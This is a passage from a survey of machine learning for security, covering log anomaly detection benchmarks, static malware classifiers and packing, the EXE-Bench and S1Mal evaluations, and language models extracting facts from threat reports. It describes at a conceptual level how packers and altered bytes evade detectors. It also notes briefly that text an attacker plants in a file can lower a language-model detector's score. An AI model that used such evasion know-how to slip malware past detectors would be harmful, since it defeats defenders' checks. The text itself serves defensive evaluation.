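In the datasets behind most published log detectors, an anomaly is a fault in a machine. BGL and Thunderbird come from supercomputers, and engineers labelled their log lines as normal or anomalous. HDFS comes from a file system that ran on more than 200 rented servers. Its 575,061 sessions each cover one block of stored data, and 2.9% are anomalous. When Wang and colleagues had language models sort BGL's anomalies by type, the groups included memory errors, kernel panics, failed network links and file systems that would not mount, but no intrusions.

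Results on these datasets are still somewhat relevant to security, because security logs also mix fixed wording with changing values, and updates change them in the same way. A detector that can't cope with new wording in BGL is unlikely to cope with it in a SOC. Good scores carry over much less reliably than poor ones. A failing memory chip causes error messages that a healthy machine seldom prints, but an intruder with a stolen password produces much the same lines as the password's owner. Attacks also account for far less than 7% of lines.

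Simple detectors can score highly on these datasets. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) examined six public collections in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*. They concluded that most of the anomalies have little to do with the order of events, which many recent detectors are designed to model, and that simple techniques achieve high detection rates. In the accompanying code, *anomaly detection log datasets*, a method that compares event counts reaches an F1 of 0.958 on HDFS after training on 1% of the normal sessions, and runs in about three seconds.

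For BGL, the code uses an even simpler rule. It takes a random 1% of the normal lines and flags any other line whose template does not appear in that sample. This catches 99.95% of the anomalous lines and wrongly flags 0.11% of the normal ones, for an F1 of 0.993.

That seems to conflict with DeepLog's many false alarms on the same logs, but two differences probably explain most of the gap. The random sample covers the whole period, so it includes normal templates that would be missing from training data drawn only from the past. The rule also judges single lines, while Le and Zhang's one-hour windows hold about 1,300 lines on average. If one normal line in 900 is a false alarm and these lines occur at random, about three quarters of normal windows contain at least one.

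Another flaw of HDFS is repetition. In Landauer and colleagues' version, 300,011 of the 558,223 normal sessions have the same event counts. Xiao and colleagues found only 589 different sets of counts across all sessions. With a random split into training and test data, 99.95% of the test sessions had the same counts as some training session, so the test mostly measured memorization.

When Xiao and colleagues kept sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split between training and test data, the F1 of a boosted-tree model fell from 0.998 to 0.582. Plain logistic regression rose from fifth to first by average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal sessions. With the BGL logs in time order, the boosted trees' F1 fell from 0.989 to 0.396.

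Le and Zhang had reached a similar conclusion four years earlier. They retested five neural detectors, most of which had reported an F1 above 0.9, and found that the problem was still unsolved. Their best results also call for caution. One network scored 0.941 on Thunderbird in time order, but that test had only 40 windows, eight of them anomalous. The score corresponds to catching all eight with one false alarm, and one miss would have lowered it to 0.875.

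Researchers still disagree about how much shuffling inflates scores. Le and Zhang found that it raised scores most for detectors trained only on normal logs. Nyyssölä and colleagues found no inflation for the simple unsupervised methods they tried, but did find it for supervised ones.

### FAME and the cost of unseen templates

A May 2026 study by Wang and colleagues shows most clearly how much a template-based detector loses. They judged each line separately, using the first 85% of each log for set-up and the last 15% for testing. The test part of BGL has 712,195 lines, of which 46,278 are anomalous. Scores here run from 0 to 100.

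| Method | BGL precision | BGL recall | BGL F1 | Thunderbird F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on Drain templates | 99.91 | 20.19 | 33.59 | 100.00 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted on each line | 80.33 | 100.00 | 89.09 | 79.14 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted on each line | 92.32 | 100.00 | 96.01 | 100.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted on each line | 94.02 | 100.00 | 96.92 | 97.13 |
| FAME, templates grouped without a language model | 97.63 | 88.80 | 93.01 | 98.69 |
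| FAME | 98.18 | 98.14 | 98.16 | 99.95 |

The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, received only the number of each line's template. In BGL, 79.8% of the anomalous test lines came from templates that did not occur in the set-up period. The forest's recall almost exactly matches the remaining 20.2%, so it evidently detected all the anomalies whose templates had occurred in that period and none of the others.

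This also qualifies the argument by Wang and colleagues that template ambiguity, where one template covers both normal and anomalous lines depending on the values, is a main difficulty of log data. Anna's transfers show that the problem is real, but it explains almost none of the forest's failure on BGL. In Thunderbird, every anomalous test line had a known template and the same forest made no mistakes, so a perfect score on that dataset is weak evidence for any detector.

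FAME uses a large language model only during set-up. Drain parses the older logs, and people label at most 100 lines per template, which came to 53,287 lines for BGL. The language model then groups the templates by type of failure, and small neural networks learn to send each raw line to the right group by its wording. If all the labelled lines in a group were anomalous, FAME flags every line sent there. In a mixed group, a small classifier decides. Once running, FAME needs neither a parser nor a large model, so it uses far less computing than prompting a large model on every line.

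Because FAME uses the words in each log line, it represents a new memory error as similar to earlier ones. It caught 97.7% of the 36,936 anomalies with unseen templates. This is strong evidence that much of the harm from new wording comes from reducing each line to a template number, and that a detector can avoid that harm.

FAME's lead over the prompted models is less secure. Its score of 98.16 is the best of five runs, and the standard deviation between runs was up to about two points. The lead also depends on which language model did the grouping. FAME scored 98.16 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 94.10 with GPT-5.4 and 92.55 with Kimi 2.5, both lower than Claude Haiku 4.5 scored by reading each line. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

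The two approaches also make different mistakes. Based on the published rates, FAME missed about 860 anomalous lines and raised about 840 false alarms, while GPT-5.4 missed none but raised about 3,850. Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompted models flag most lines, but GPT-5.4's precision implies that it flagged only about 7% of them. Where a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm, GPT-5.4's result might be better.

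For either approach, how rare malicious lines are would matter more than these differences. FAME's false positive rate on BGL works out at about 0.13%. At that rate, if one line in 100,000 were malicious, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

### Reading raw lines with a language model

Wang and colleagues' results support dropping the parser and giving a language model each line as written. Le and Zhang had already proposed working without a parser in *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (2021), arguing that imperfect parsing loses the meaning of messages and makes detection less accurate. According to *LLM4Log*, some detection studies now use raw or lightly cleaned lines.

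*Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) compares ways of adapting language models on the BGL, HDFS and Thunderbird logs. The models were trained on earlier logs and tested on later ones. The best fine-tuned models, which had extra training on labelled logs, averaged an F1 score of about 99. Models given only written instructions, with or without a few examples, averaged 58 to 61.

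That is far below the 89 to 97 that Wang and colleagues got from prompting on BGL. Model size probably explains much of the gap, since no model in the September study had more than about eight billion parameters. The prompts also differed, as Wang and colleagues gave their models at least one anomalous line from every template known to contain any.

FAME's result on unseen templates gives fairly good support to the claim that language models tolerate new wording within a single system. Much simpler models can also benefit from word-based input. On the last 30% of BGL, Xiao and colleagues' boosted trees had an average precision of 0.676 with word-based input and 0.448 with template counts, but the counts did better in the earliest test period.

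Moving to a different system is much harder. When Xiao and colleagues trained a word-based detector on HDFS and tested it on BGL, its average precision was 0.191, compared with about 0.10 for ranking the windows at random. Letting the detector use BGL's templates, without their labels, raised this to 0.325. They used a small model of word meanings, and a large language model should transfer better. Patel (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection*, found that GPT-4 reached an F1 of 81 to 88 on four public datasets with no examples.

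But those datasets have been public for years, so GPT-4's training data may have included them or papers about them. Ruling this out would require testing on unpublished logs.

Noisy data seems to do less damage than it once did. When Le and Zhang mislabelled 1% of the HDFS training logs, LogRobust's F1 fell by 37%. Li and colleagues corrupted the logs' structure, their meaning or the training labels at rates of 5%, 15% and 25%. A fine-tuned Llama2-7B kept a high F1 throughout, though its F1 fell more with changed meanings and wrong labels than with damaged structure.

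Their summary score for robustness measures only how much of its original F1 a model keeps, so a high score does not imply a high F1. A prompted model that reasoned step by step scored a perfect 100 for robustness with an average F1 of 61.

A language model that reads raw lines sees the size and destination of the third transfer in Anna's example, but it still can't tell from the line whether eight gigabytes is a lot for this server or whether the address belongs to a client. Patel found that language models were weak on unusual numbers for this kind of reason, and that they could give different answers for the same log sequence on different runs. The models tested were GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Newer models are probably better with numbers, but they would still need to know what is normal on that server.

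Judging one line at a time also skips the grouping step. Five hundred failed logins in a minute are a clear sign of password guessing, though a single failed login is routine.

None of these tests involved an attacker, and few public datasets could support a test that did. Landauer and colleagues' code covers two datasets made for intrusion detection. One of them, ADFA, contains only numeric codes in place of words, as Nyyssölä and colleagues point out, so it can't be used to test whether reading the words helps. The AIT Log Data Set is more suitable. It has logs from eight simulated company networks, with labels on the lines that belong to attacks.

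Chagna and Goldschmidt (2026), in *Next-Generation Cyberattack Detection with Large Language Models*, built their own data and tested two existing detectors on samples with varying shares of attacks. RoBERTa, a small language model they had fine-tuned for the task, labelled every sample as normal. LogBERT, which learns from normal logs, caught no attacks when attacks made up 20% of the test.

LogBERT's published figures are odd, though. It caught none of 8,000 attacks when they made up 80% of the test, but 3,418 of 10,000 when they made up all of it. A detector with a fixed threshold judges each sample the same way whatever else is in the test, so the samples or the set-up probably changed between runs. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how LogBERT would do on real attacks.

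## Reading program files: raw bytes, packed code and decompiled text

Unlike a model that reads logs of what programs have already done, a static model classifies a program from its file alone, before it runs. Suppose the e-mail attachment from the earlier example is called invoice.exe, and it encrypts every document on the machine and demands payment. The instructions for this are somewhere in a few hundred thousand bytes, and the model's designers have to choose how to represent those bytes as input.

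### Three ways to represent a program

The EMBER feature list turns any Windows program into a fixed-length row of numbers. One of the numbers is the count of strings that look like web addresses. For invoice.exe, the row might show imports of functions that list files and encrypt data, but a backup program imports the same functions. The row doesn't show the order in which invoice.exe calls them, or that it deletes the original files afterwards. It also contains only what the list's designers thought worth measuring.

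MalConv replaces each of the first two million bytes with eight numbers learned in training, then slides filters along the file, each responding to a short pattern. It keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and a final layer turns these responses into a score. MalConv can therefore detect that a pattern occurs, but not where it occurs or what comes before it. It also ignores everything after the two-millionth byte.

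Other networks cut the file much earlier and lose little accuracy. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on only the first 50,000 bytes of each program. Its accuracy was 98.13%, and quadrupling the input raised that only to 98.48%. Most of the evidence the model used must have been near the front of the file, which holds the headers and usually the beginning of the code.

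The third option is to decompile the program and give the text to a language model. Compilation discards variable names, comments and much of the structure, so a decompiler such as Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, can only approximate the original source code. In the decompiled text of invoice.exe, a model could read the loop that opens each document, encrypts it and deletes the original, which neither of the other representations shows directly.

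Decompilers make mistakes, however, and different decompilers produce different code from the same program. The code can also be very long. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (Chawla and Prasad, 2026) describes a 187-kilobyte program that became about 2.5 megabytes of code. Many of the study's files were too long for the models, and the researchers could use only about 240 of 428 malicious programs and 365 of 991 harmless ones. Decompiled code also leaves out most of what a program stores as data, such as a second program hidden among its images.

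### Packing

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores the original in memory and starts it when someone runs the file. A packed invoice.exe consists of that routine and a block of scrambled bytes. Its import list may cover only what the routine needs, MalConv's filters run over bytes that look random, and a decompiler produces readable code for the routine but not for the part that encrypts documents.

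UPX, a popular packer, restores the whole program in one step. More elaborate packers unpack in several layers or mix the unpacking code with the original code, and the most complex unpack as little as one instruction at a time. Tools that try to unpack any file automatically usually assume that the whole original program is in memory at some point, so they fail on packers that only unpack it piece by piece.

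A detector that flagged every packed file would also flag legitimate software, because software companies use packers to make programs smaller and protect them from copying. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reports that, among files a security vendor had collected from customers over about three years, at least 75% of the malicious files and up to 50% of the benign ones were packed.

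### What classifiers learn from packed files

Many experts had assumed that static classifiers do well on packed malware only because they detect the packing. To test this, Aghakhani and colleagues gathered 50,724 Windows programs, packed most of them again with nine off-the-shelf packers, and trained classifiers on various mixtures. They report results for a random forest that used 56,543 features, including header fields, imports and short byte sequences.

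A classifier can learn to treat packing as a sign of malware if its training data are carelessly chosen. One that had seen only packed malware and unpacked benign programs wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked benign files, but 23.40% of packed benign ones. A more extreme test used four packers for the benign training files and five others for the malware, then swapped the two groups of packers for the test files. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, far below guessing, because the classifier had learned to recognise the packers.

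When both classes used the same packers, the classifier did surprisingly well. Trained only on packed programs, it wrongly flagged about 12% of benign files and missed about 11% of malware. It could still tell the classes apart because packers leave traces of the original program. UPX keeps one imported function from each library the program used, and most packers leave the headers of embedded files unchanged. Headers of .CAB archives, a format Windows uses to bundle files, were among the most useful clues. They occurred in 6,717 of the benign programs and 1,269 of the malicious ones. Such clues separate the classes in a given collection but have little to do with what a program does.

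Clues of this kind can fail when the packer changes. The researchers left each packer out of the training data in turn and tested on it. For six of the nine, the false positive rate stayed between about 5% and 17%, but it was 44% for tElock, 47% for PECompact and 83% for kkrunchy. Kkrunchy strips out version information that the classifier relied on. When the researchers trained the classifier on files they had packed themselves and tested it on packed files from real use, it missed about 42% of the malware. That is probably the most relevant figure, because malware authors often write their own packers.

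The researchers also wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program. The classifier still reached 73% accuracy, because benign files in the collection were larger and encryption doesn't hide size. Once they removed file size and overall randomness from the features and reselected from the rest, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as chance. A tool that ran the file could still recover the whole program, because this packer stores the key next to the encrypted code, but the classifier couldn't recover it from static features.

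Commercial products had the same bias. In February 2019 the researchers submitted packed files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Six of those engines used machine learning on static features, and each flagged between 67% and 92% of the packed benign programs, depending on the packer. These products may have improved since then.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) concludes that models can tell packed files apart if the packers are not too novel and are properly represented in the training data. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) attributes the limited effect of common packers to the parts of the file they leave unchanged.

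Recent work suggests that better-balanced training data shifts the problem without removing it. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained a neural network on six mixtures of packed and unpacked files from Aghakhani and colleagues' collection. They then used a tool that approximates a model with a small decision tree to find which features mattered most. When all the malware was packed and none of the benign software was, the top feature was usually the string "QQSV", which is how a common sequence of compiled instructions reads as text. It appeared in 3,018 of 4,396 benign files and about 340 malicious ones, because packing had scrambled it in the malware.

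When the mixture contained more packed benign files, the network switched to byte patterns from digital certificates, which software companies use to sign their programs. These patterns still dominated when every file in both classes was packed. Mohammed and Zhang classify 85–90% of the important features as unrelated to malicious behaviour.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A signature is a reasonable sign that a program is harmless, so relying on it is not as bad as relying on "QQSV". However, a byte pattern doesn't establish that the signature is valid, and malware such as Stuxnet carried valid ones. The tool also describes its own simplified tree rather than the model itself. When the analysis was repeated on EMBER features, the tree used one feature in two of the three runs and two in the other, and the features were different each time. If the detector depended on one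 feature, the tree would probably have used the same one in every run. More likely, EMBER contains many interchangeable clues and the small tree happens to pick one or two of them.

Eljamal and Hendawi's transformer shows the effect of packing more directly. They sorted their test files by entropy, a measure of randomness that runs from 0 to 8 bits per byte and is highest for compressed or encrypted data. Overall, the model wrongly flagged 1.94% of benign files. Among the 5,011 files with entropy above 7, it wrongly flagged 14.24% of benign files and missed only 0.08% of the malware. The model had in effect learned that scrambled files are malicious. This did not show in its accuracy, which was 99.06% on this group, higher than on the rest, because these rates imply that only about 300 of the files were benign.

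### What Cohen proved

Better features can't remove every error. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every computer virus without making mistakes. Aghakhani and colleagues explain that this is because a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem, which means determining whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

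Cohen's argument that no virus detector can be perfect also has a more direct form. Given a supposedly perfect detector, a virus writer could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". The detector would be wrong about this program either way.

The theorem rules out a detector that always gives a verdict and is right about every possible program. Because it assumes nothing about how the detector works, it covers both static and behavioural analysis and would apply to any future AI model that runs on a computer.

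The theorem still allows useful detectors. A detector can avoid one kind of error entirely by accepting the other. For example, a company that allows only programs on an approved list will never run an unknown virus, but it will block a lot of harmless software. A detector can also be right about almost every program that people actually write, since the proof needs only one contrived program to defeat each detector. The theorem sets no minimum for the false positive rate or the share of malware missed on real files, so both have to be measured.

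### EXE-Bench

EXE-Bench, a July 2026 benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, is the broadest recent measurement of static detectors. It compares 30 models, all trained on the same programs, dated 2017 or earlier. One model uses gradient-boosted trees on EMBER features. Five, including MalConv, are neural networks that read raw bytes. The other 24 are variants of four of those networks, and each variant classifies a file by voting over many altered copies or pieces of it.

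This table shows the four scores, each between 0 and 1, and their average for five of the models.

| Model | At deployment | Later years | Under attack | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn (first 100 KB) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv (first 2 MB) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 (file as a grey image) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
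| BBDnn, voting over copies with bytes deleted | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

The deployment score is the F1 on a random tenth of the same collection, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%. The voting models keep their majority rule instead. Most papers report this test, but it doesn't show a clear difference between the trees and MalConv.

The score for later years comes from Speakeasy, a second collection of 125,921 files gathered in 2022. Ponte and colleagues sorted these files into ten four-month periods from January 2019 to April 2022, computed the F1 for each period at the original threshold, and averaged the results, giving more weight to periods with more files.

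The attack score is based on 5,000 unpacked programs from the original test files, altered so that they still work. One attack overwrites an obsolete header, another inserts bytes before the first section, and another copies in data from harmless programs. An automated search tried up to 500 versions of each file against the detector. The score summarises how the share of malware the detector catches falls as more bytes are changed, and a score of 1 would mean that no attack worked. The voting models were too slow to attack directly, so they were tested only on files optimised against other models, which probably inflates their scores.

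The speed score is e^(−t), where t is the average time per file in seconds on an ordinary processor. A model that takes one second scores 0.37, and one that takes three seconds scores 0.05.

The trees lead on everything except speed, and Ponte and colleagues conclude that expert-designed features are still useful. The evidence for this is good but narrow, because only one of the 30 models uses such features and the rest share a few designs trained on about 600,000 files. The benchmark leaves out transformers because of their memory use, and models based on disassembled code because packing so often ruins the disassembly. BBDnn does nearly as well as the trees under attack, but this may be partly a side effect of reading only the first 100 kilobytes of each file, since anything an attacker adds after that point has no effect on it.

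The scores for later years depend on unreliable dates in the files. Ponte and colleagues used the timestamp that a compiler writes into the header, which a malware author can set to anything. They discarded impossible values, such as dates in the future, but a plausible false date would get through. They also tried a better source, VirusTotal's first-seen date for each file, but VirusTotal had only 33% of the files, and only 7% of those had a usable first-seen date. VirusTotal's submission dates were no better, since 45% of the files it had were submitted after the collection closed.

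If age were the main cause of the lower scores, they should fall steadily from one period to the next, but the scores of the best six models went up and down. The paper suggests false timestamps and periods with few samples as possible explanations. F1 also depends on the share of malware in each period, which varied. The later scores are therefore good evidence that the networks performed worse than the trees on a different and newer collection, but they don't reliably show how fast any of the models goes out of date.

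### Language models on decompiled code

Chawla and Prasad decompiled programs with Ghidra and asked language models whether each was malware, without giving any examples. On files from 2017, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 80.1% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.2%. Llama 3.3 70B was right only 48.1% of the time because it flagged most of the harmless files. A boosted-tree model trained on static features of 1,200 files from the same collection reached 98.5%.

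In a test on files from 2025, Gemini's accuracy fell to 64.2%. Fine-tuning on 200 of the older files raised it to 83.2%. The paper reports that this beat the boosted trees, at about 74%, but its own counts for the trees are 130 correct verdicts out of 148, which is 88%. The set contained 120 malicious files and only 28 benign ones, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 81%. The fine-tuned model wrongly flagged six of the 28. The benign files were system drivers and similar low-level tools, chosen because they resemble malware. This made the test hard, but it was too small to rank detectors.

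Most of the somewhat newer models tested did better when given output from two decompilers instead of one. In *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, Efe and Raina (2026) compiled 50 harmless and 50 malicious programs for Linux and ran each through Ghidra and RetDec. With both versions in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an F1 of 92.5, up from 88.9 with either one alone. GPT-5.4-mini went from 71.8 with Ghidra alone to 79.5 with both. Four of the five models improved, mostly by missing less malware, and Qwen3-35B got slightly worse.

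This supports the idea that part of the weakness lies in the decompiled text rather than in the model. However, none of the programs was packed, and 26 of the 50 malicious ones came from two well-known families, Mirai and MyDoom, which language models' training data may well have described. Efe and Raina deliberately chose small, cheap models because a company would have to run them on many files. Larger models would probably score higher.

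*A First Look* also cites results from 2026 that are closer to those of conventional detectors. MARS, which gives language models a bundle of evidence about each file, reached between 85.9% and 96.2% accuracy on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. Kurlandski and colleagues trained language models specifically on malware, using about 800,000 programs, and reached an AUC of up to 0.996 on decompiled code.

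### S1Mal and the value of a trained readout

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* proposed a detector called S1Mal in November 2026. S1Mal uses a "System One" model, CLM-8B, which takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. The detector works in four steps.

1. Static tools analyse the file on an isolated machine. They extract headers, imports and strings, decompile the code, and match it against rules that name capabilities, such as writing code into another process.
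2. A program turns the results into a plain-text description, with up to 16 of the most suspicious-looking decompiled functions. It leaves out details that differ between the collections for irrelevant reasons. In a pilot, the year in the timestamp alone had separated malware from benign files with an AUC of 0.83.
3. CLM-8B answers 32 questions about the description. Of these, 28 ask about malicious behaviour, such as recording keystrokes or deleting backups, and four ask about signs of harmless software, such as being an installer.
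4. Boosted trees combine the 32 answers with the score of another classifier, which trained on the model's internal representation of the text, a list of 4,096 numbers. The trees give the final score.

The training malware first appeared no later than October 2019, and the test malware was from January to September 2020. Near-copies, which made up 79.8% of the main malware collection, were removed. Every detector in this table has a threshold meant to give an FPR of 1%.

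| What produces the score | AUC | Malware caught | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question: is this malware? | 0.719 | 8.8% | 1.16% |
| 32 questions and boosted trees | 0.976 | 57.9% | 1.19% |
| Classifier on the internal representation | 0.994 | 90.9% | 1.11% |
| S1Mal (questions and representation) | 0.995 | 93.5% | 1.45% |
| Classifier on extracted facts, no language model | 0.990 | 88.2% | 1.91% |

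The first three rows use the same model and text, so the difference is in how the detector gets a verdict from the model. The direct question did badly with all 13 models in the study, with AUCs from 0.40 to 0.86. Rewording the question changed about a quarter of CLM-8B's verdicts.

One reason is that the readouts were trained on thousands of labelled programs, and the direct question made no use of that data. Another is that most of the evidence comes from combinations of behaviours. Packing, or starting automatically with Windows, is common in harmless software, but the two together with keystroke recording are much more suspicious. For all 13 models, a fixed formula that treats each behaviour as independent evidence did worse than a trained combination of the same answers.

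Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, separated malware from harmless software with an AUC of 0.9955 when it used CLM-8B's internal representation as input. The model had evidently encoded the difference that its direct answer missed, but nothing in its training had connected that difference to the word "malware" in the question. All the models in this comparison were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, and the gap between direct answers and classification from the representation might be smaller for a much stronger model.

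The language model's contribution is less clear. A simple classifier on the extracted facts, with no language model, already scored 0.990. Adding the decompiled functions to the facts raised the AUC of the internal-representation classifier by about 0.01, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A general-purpose embedding model, which turns text into numbers and was not built for making decisions, did as well as S1Mal at the 1% threshold. S1Mal's clearest advantage is its higher detection rate at an FPR of 0.1%. Its 32 answers also give an analyst some idea of why it flagged a file.

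S1Mal never runs a program, so it can't analyze the payload of a packed one until it is unpacked, and text that an attacker plants in a file can lower its score. Its detection rate showed no significant downward trend over the nine test months, but at the same threshold it caught only 55% of malware from another collection, SOREL-20M, while the simple classifier on extracted facts caught 66%. The SOREL-20M files dated from 2017, before most of S1Mal's training malware, so they weren't new kinds of attack. A change of source can lower detection this much by itself, so the drop in EXE-Bench should be attributed to age only with caution.

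## Reading text written by people: threat reports and e-mail

Program files and logs have some fixed fields, but threat reports and e-mails are mostly prose. Security teams want software to read them for two purposes.

One task is extracting facts from threat reports. Security companies often publish these reports after investigating an attack, and other companies want the facts in a form their detectors can use. The facts include the group responsible, its techniques, and indicators such as the domains and file hashes it used. Analysts usually record techniques as entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that numbers and defines each method of attack.

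The other purpose is phishing detection, which assigns one label to a whole message. A program that extracts facts well from threat reports may still be poor at spotting phishing, because phishing messages are meant to deceive the reader rather than inform them.

### Errors in one paragraph of a report

Suppose a vendor investigates invoice.exe, the attachment from the earlier example, and publishes this invented paragraph:

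> Slate Heron, which other vendors track as Copper Finch, e-mailed invoice.exe to accounting staff in March. The program contacted google.com to confirm that it was online, then downloaded a second file from invoice-files.example. It wrote its own location to the Run key in the Windows registry. We found no evidence that the attackers exploited the flaw in the company's VPN software, though they may have done so against an earlier victim.

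A poorly written program would list both domains as indicators. Companies load shared indicators into blocklists, so this error would block or flag ordinary web searches at every company that used the list. *A SoK for SoCs* therefore treats a wrong indicator as worse than a missed one, which loses only one chance of detection.

A program that overlooked the words "no evidence" would record the VPN flaw as the way the attackers got in. The company might then write a rule for attacks on its VPN and leave its mail filter unchanged. A program that missed the word "may" would record a guess about the earlier victim as fact, and this error is harder to notice because the guess could be right.

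If the program files Slate Heron and Copper Finch as two groups when they are one, an analyst who looks up either name gets only part of the group's history. Detection rules based on that part will miss the methods recorded only under the other name.

The sentence about the Run key describes a technique without naming it. Windows starts the programs listed in that key whenever a user logs in, so the entry keeps the malware running after a restart. ATT&CK calls this Boot or Logon Autostart Execution, a name that shares no important words with the sentence. *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical sentence to show why matching words is not enough. If a program misses the technique, the company is left without a rule for new Run entries. Missing the technique matters more than missing a domain, because attackers can replace a domain within days but tend to keep their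 methods.

Real reports are harder to interpret than this paragraph. The evidence for a technique may be spread over several sentences, and different writers describe the same behaviour in different words (*TRACE-CTI*, 2026).

### Results on full-length reports

Many early tests of language models on this task used single sentences or short paragraphs and reported precision between 0.83 and 0.89. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used 350 complete reports instead, with an average length of 3,009 words. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 for four kinds of fact. These are the ranges across the three models when the prompt contained no examples:

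| Fact to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Group responsible | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign (the group and its start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Software flaws exploited | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Way in, such as a phishing link | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

Public catalogues give each software flaw a number in a fixed format, which is easy to find in a text. As the row on software flaws shows, the models found about nine in ten of the right ones, but around 30% of the flaws they listed were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues attribute these errors to the fact that a report on one attack often also mentions other groups, and flaws that the attackers used elsewhere. *Time for aCTIon* (2023) had similarly noted that a program can correctly recognise the name of malware that has no bearing on the incident.

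Fine-tuning on 70% of the reports raised Gemini's F1 for identifying how the attackers got in from 0.71 to 0.87, but lowered GPT-4o's F1 for identifying the attacking group from 0.87 to 0.68.

The researchers also measured consistency by running each extraction ten times with settings that minimise randomness. Their intervals for average performance were at most 0.02 wide, which is weak support for calling the models inconsistent. However, the intervals describe averages, and two runs can get the same score while making different mistakes.

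The evidence that GPT-4o's confidence is unreliable is stronger. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it assigns a probability of 90%. GPT-4o's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 to 28 percentage points, depending on the kind of fact. A company that automatically accepted extractions above some confidence level would therefore not know how many of them were wrong. The researchers could measure this only for GPT-4o, because the other two models did not provide the necessary probabilities.

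Some of the paper's worst results come from tests of memory. When the models had to profile a group from its name and a short description, they recovered at most 17% of the flaws it had exploited. This is a good reason not to use such models to look up facts, but it has little bearing on how well they read.

### How well people agree on techniques

Mapping a report to ATT&CK is hard for people too. Researchers often measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

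κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts check 100 sentences for one technique. Each finds it in ten sentences, seven of them the same. They give the same answer for 94 sentences, but two people marking ten sentences each at random would agree on 82% on average. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.67. If we treat one analyst's answers as the truth, the other has a precision and recall of 0.7, and so an F1 of 0.7. Kappa and F1 are usually close for rare labels, so kappa gives a rough idea of the F1 that a competent person would get.

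Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports, choosing from 211 ATT&CK techniques. Of the sentences that described any technique, 40% described more than one. The annotators' mean agreement (kappa) was 0.68, and agreement was below 0.7 for 43% of the techniques that occurred. These agreement figures are uncertain because the annotators compared labels on samples of about a tenth of the data, and half of the techniques occurred five times or fewer in the whole dataset.

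The best of the seven open models tested, DeepSeek-V2.5, reached an F1 of only 0.22. Human disagreement can't explain a gap that large. But all seven models were old or fairly small by 2026 standards and ran in compressed form. They also seem to have judged each sentence separately, while the annotators worked through whole reports.

Scores depend heavily on the benchmark. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole reports and asked it to reason step by step. It reached an F1 of 0.58 on their collection of 150 reports, but the same method scored 0.13 on a corrected version of TRAM, an older collection with many labelling errors. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, tested GPT-4o on articles from the daily work of Microsoft's analysts, and their precision and recall figures imply an F1 of 0.25. The prompts, labels and averaging methods differed, so a score for "technique extraction"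 means little unless the reader knows all three.

Cheng and colleagues improved on a single prompt by separating the search for techniques from the checking. Applied to the Run key sentence, their system would work as follows:

1. A language model splits the report into single actions, such as "wrote its own location to the Run key".
2. An ordinary program, with no language model, finds the few sentences in the report that best match each action.
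3. The language model proposes several techniques for the action, including unlikely ones.
4. The model compares each proposal with those sentences and ATT&CK's definition, gives it a confidence score, and keeps it if the score is at least 0.7.

With GPT-4o, this raised the F1 from 0.58 to 0.87. Removing the splitting step lowered recall from 96% to 76%, and removing the checking step lowered precision from 82% to 56%. Agreement between annotators (kappa) on this collection was 0.76, so GPT-4o's result is about as good as the labels can measure.

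The gain was much smaller with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.65 to 0.71, and DeepSeek v3.2 from 0.63 to 0.71. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.68 to 0.62 because it accepted too many proposals. Raising its threshold to 0.85 brought it to 0.71. The design probably suits GPT-4o especially well, and six to nine points is a more realistic estimate of the gain with a newer model.

### Misreading, missing context and strict scoring

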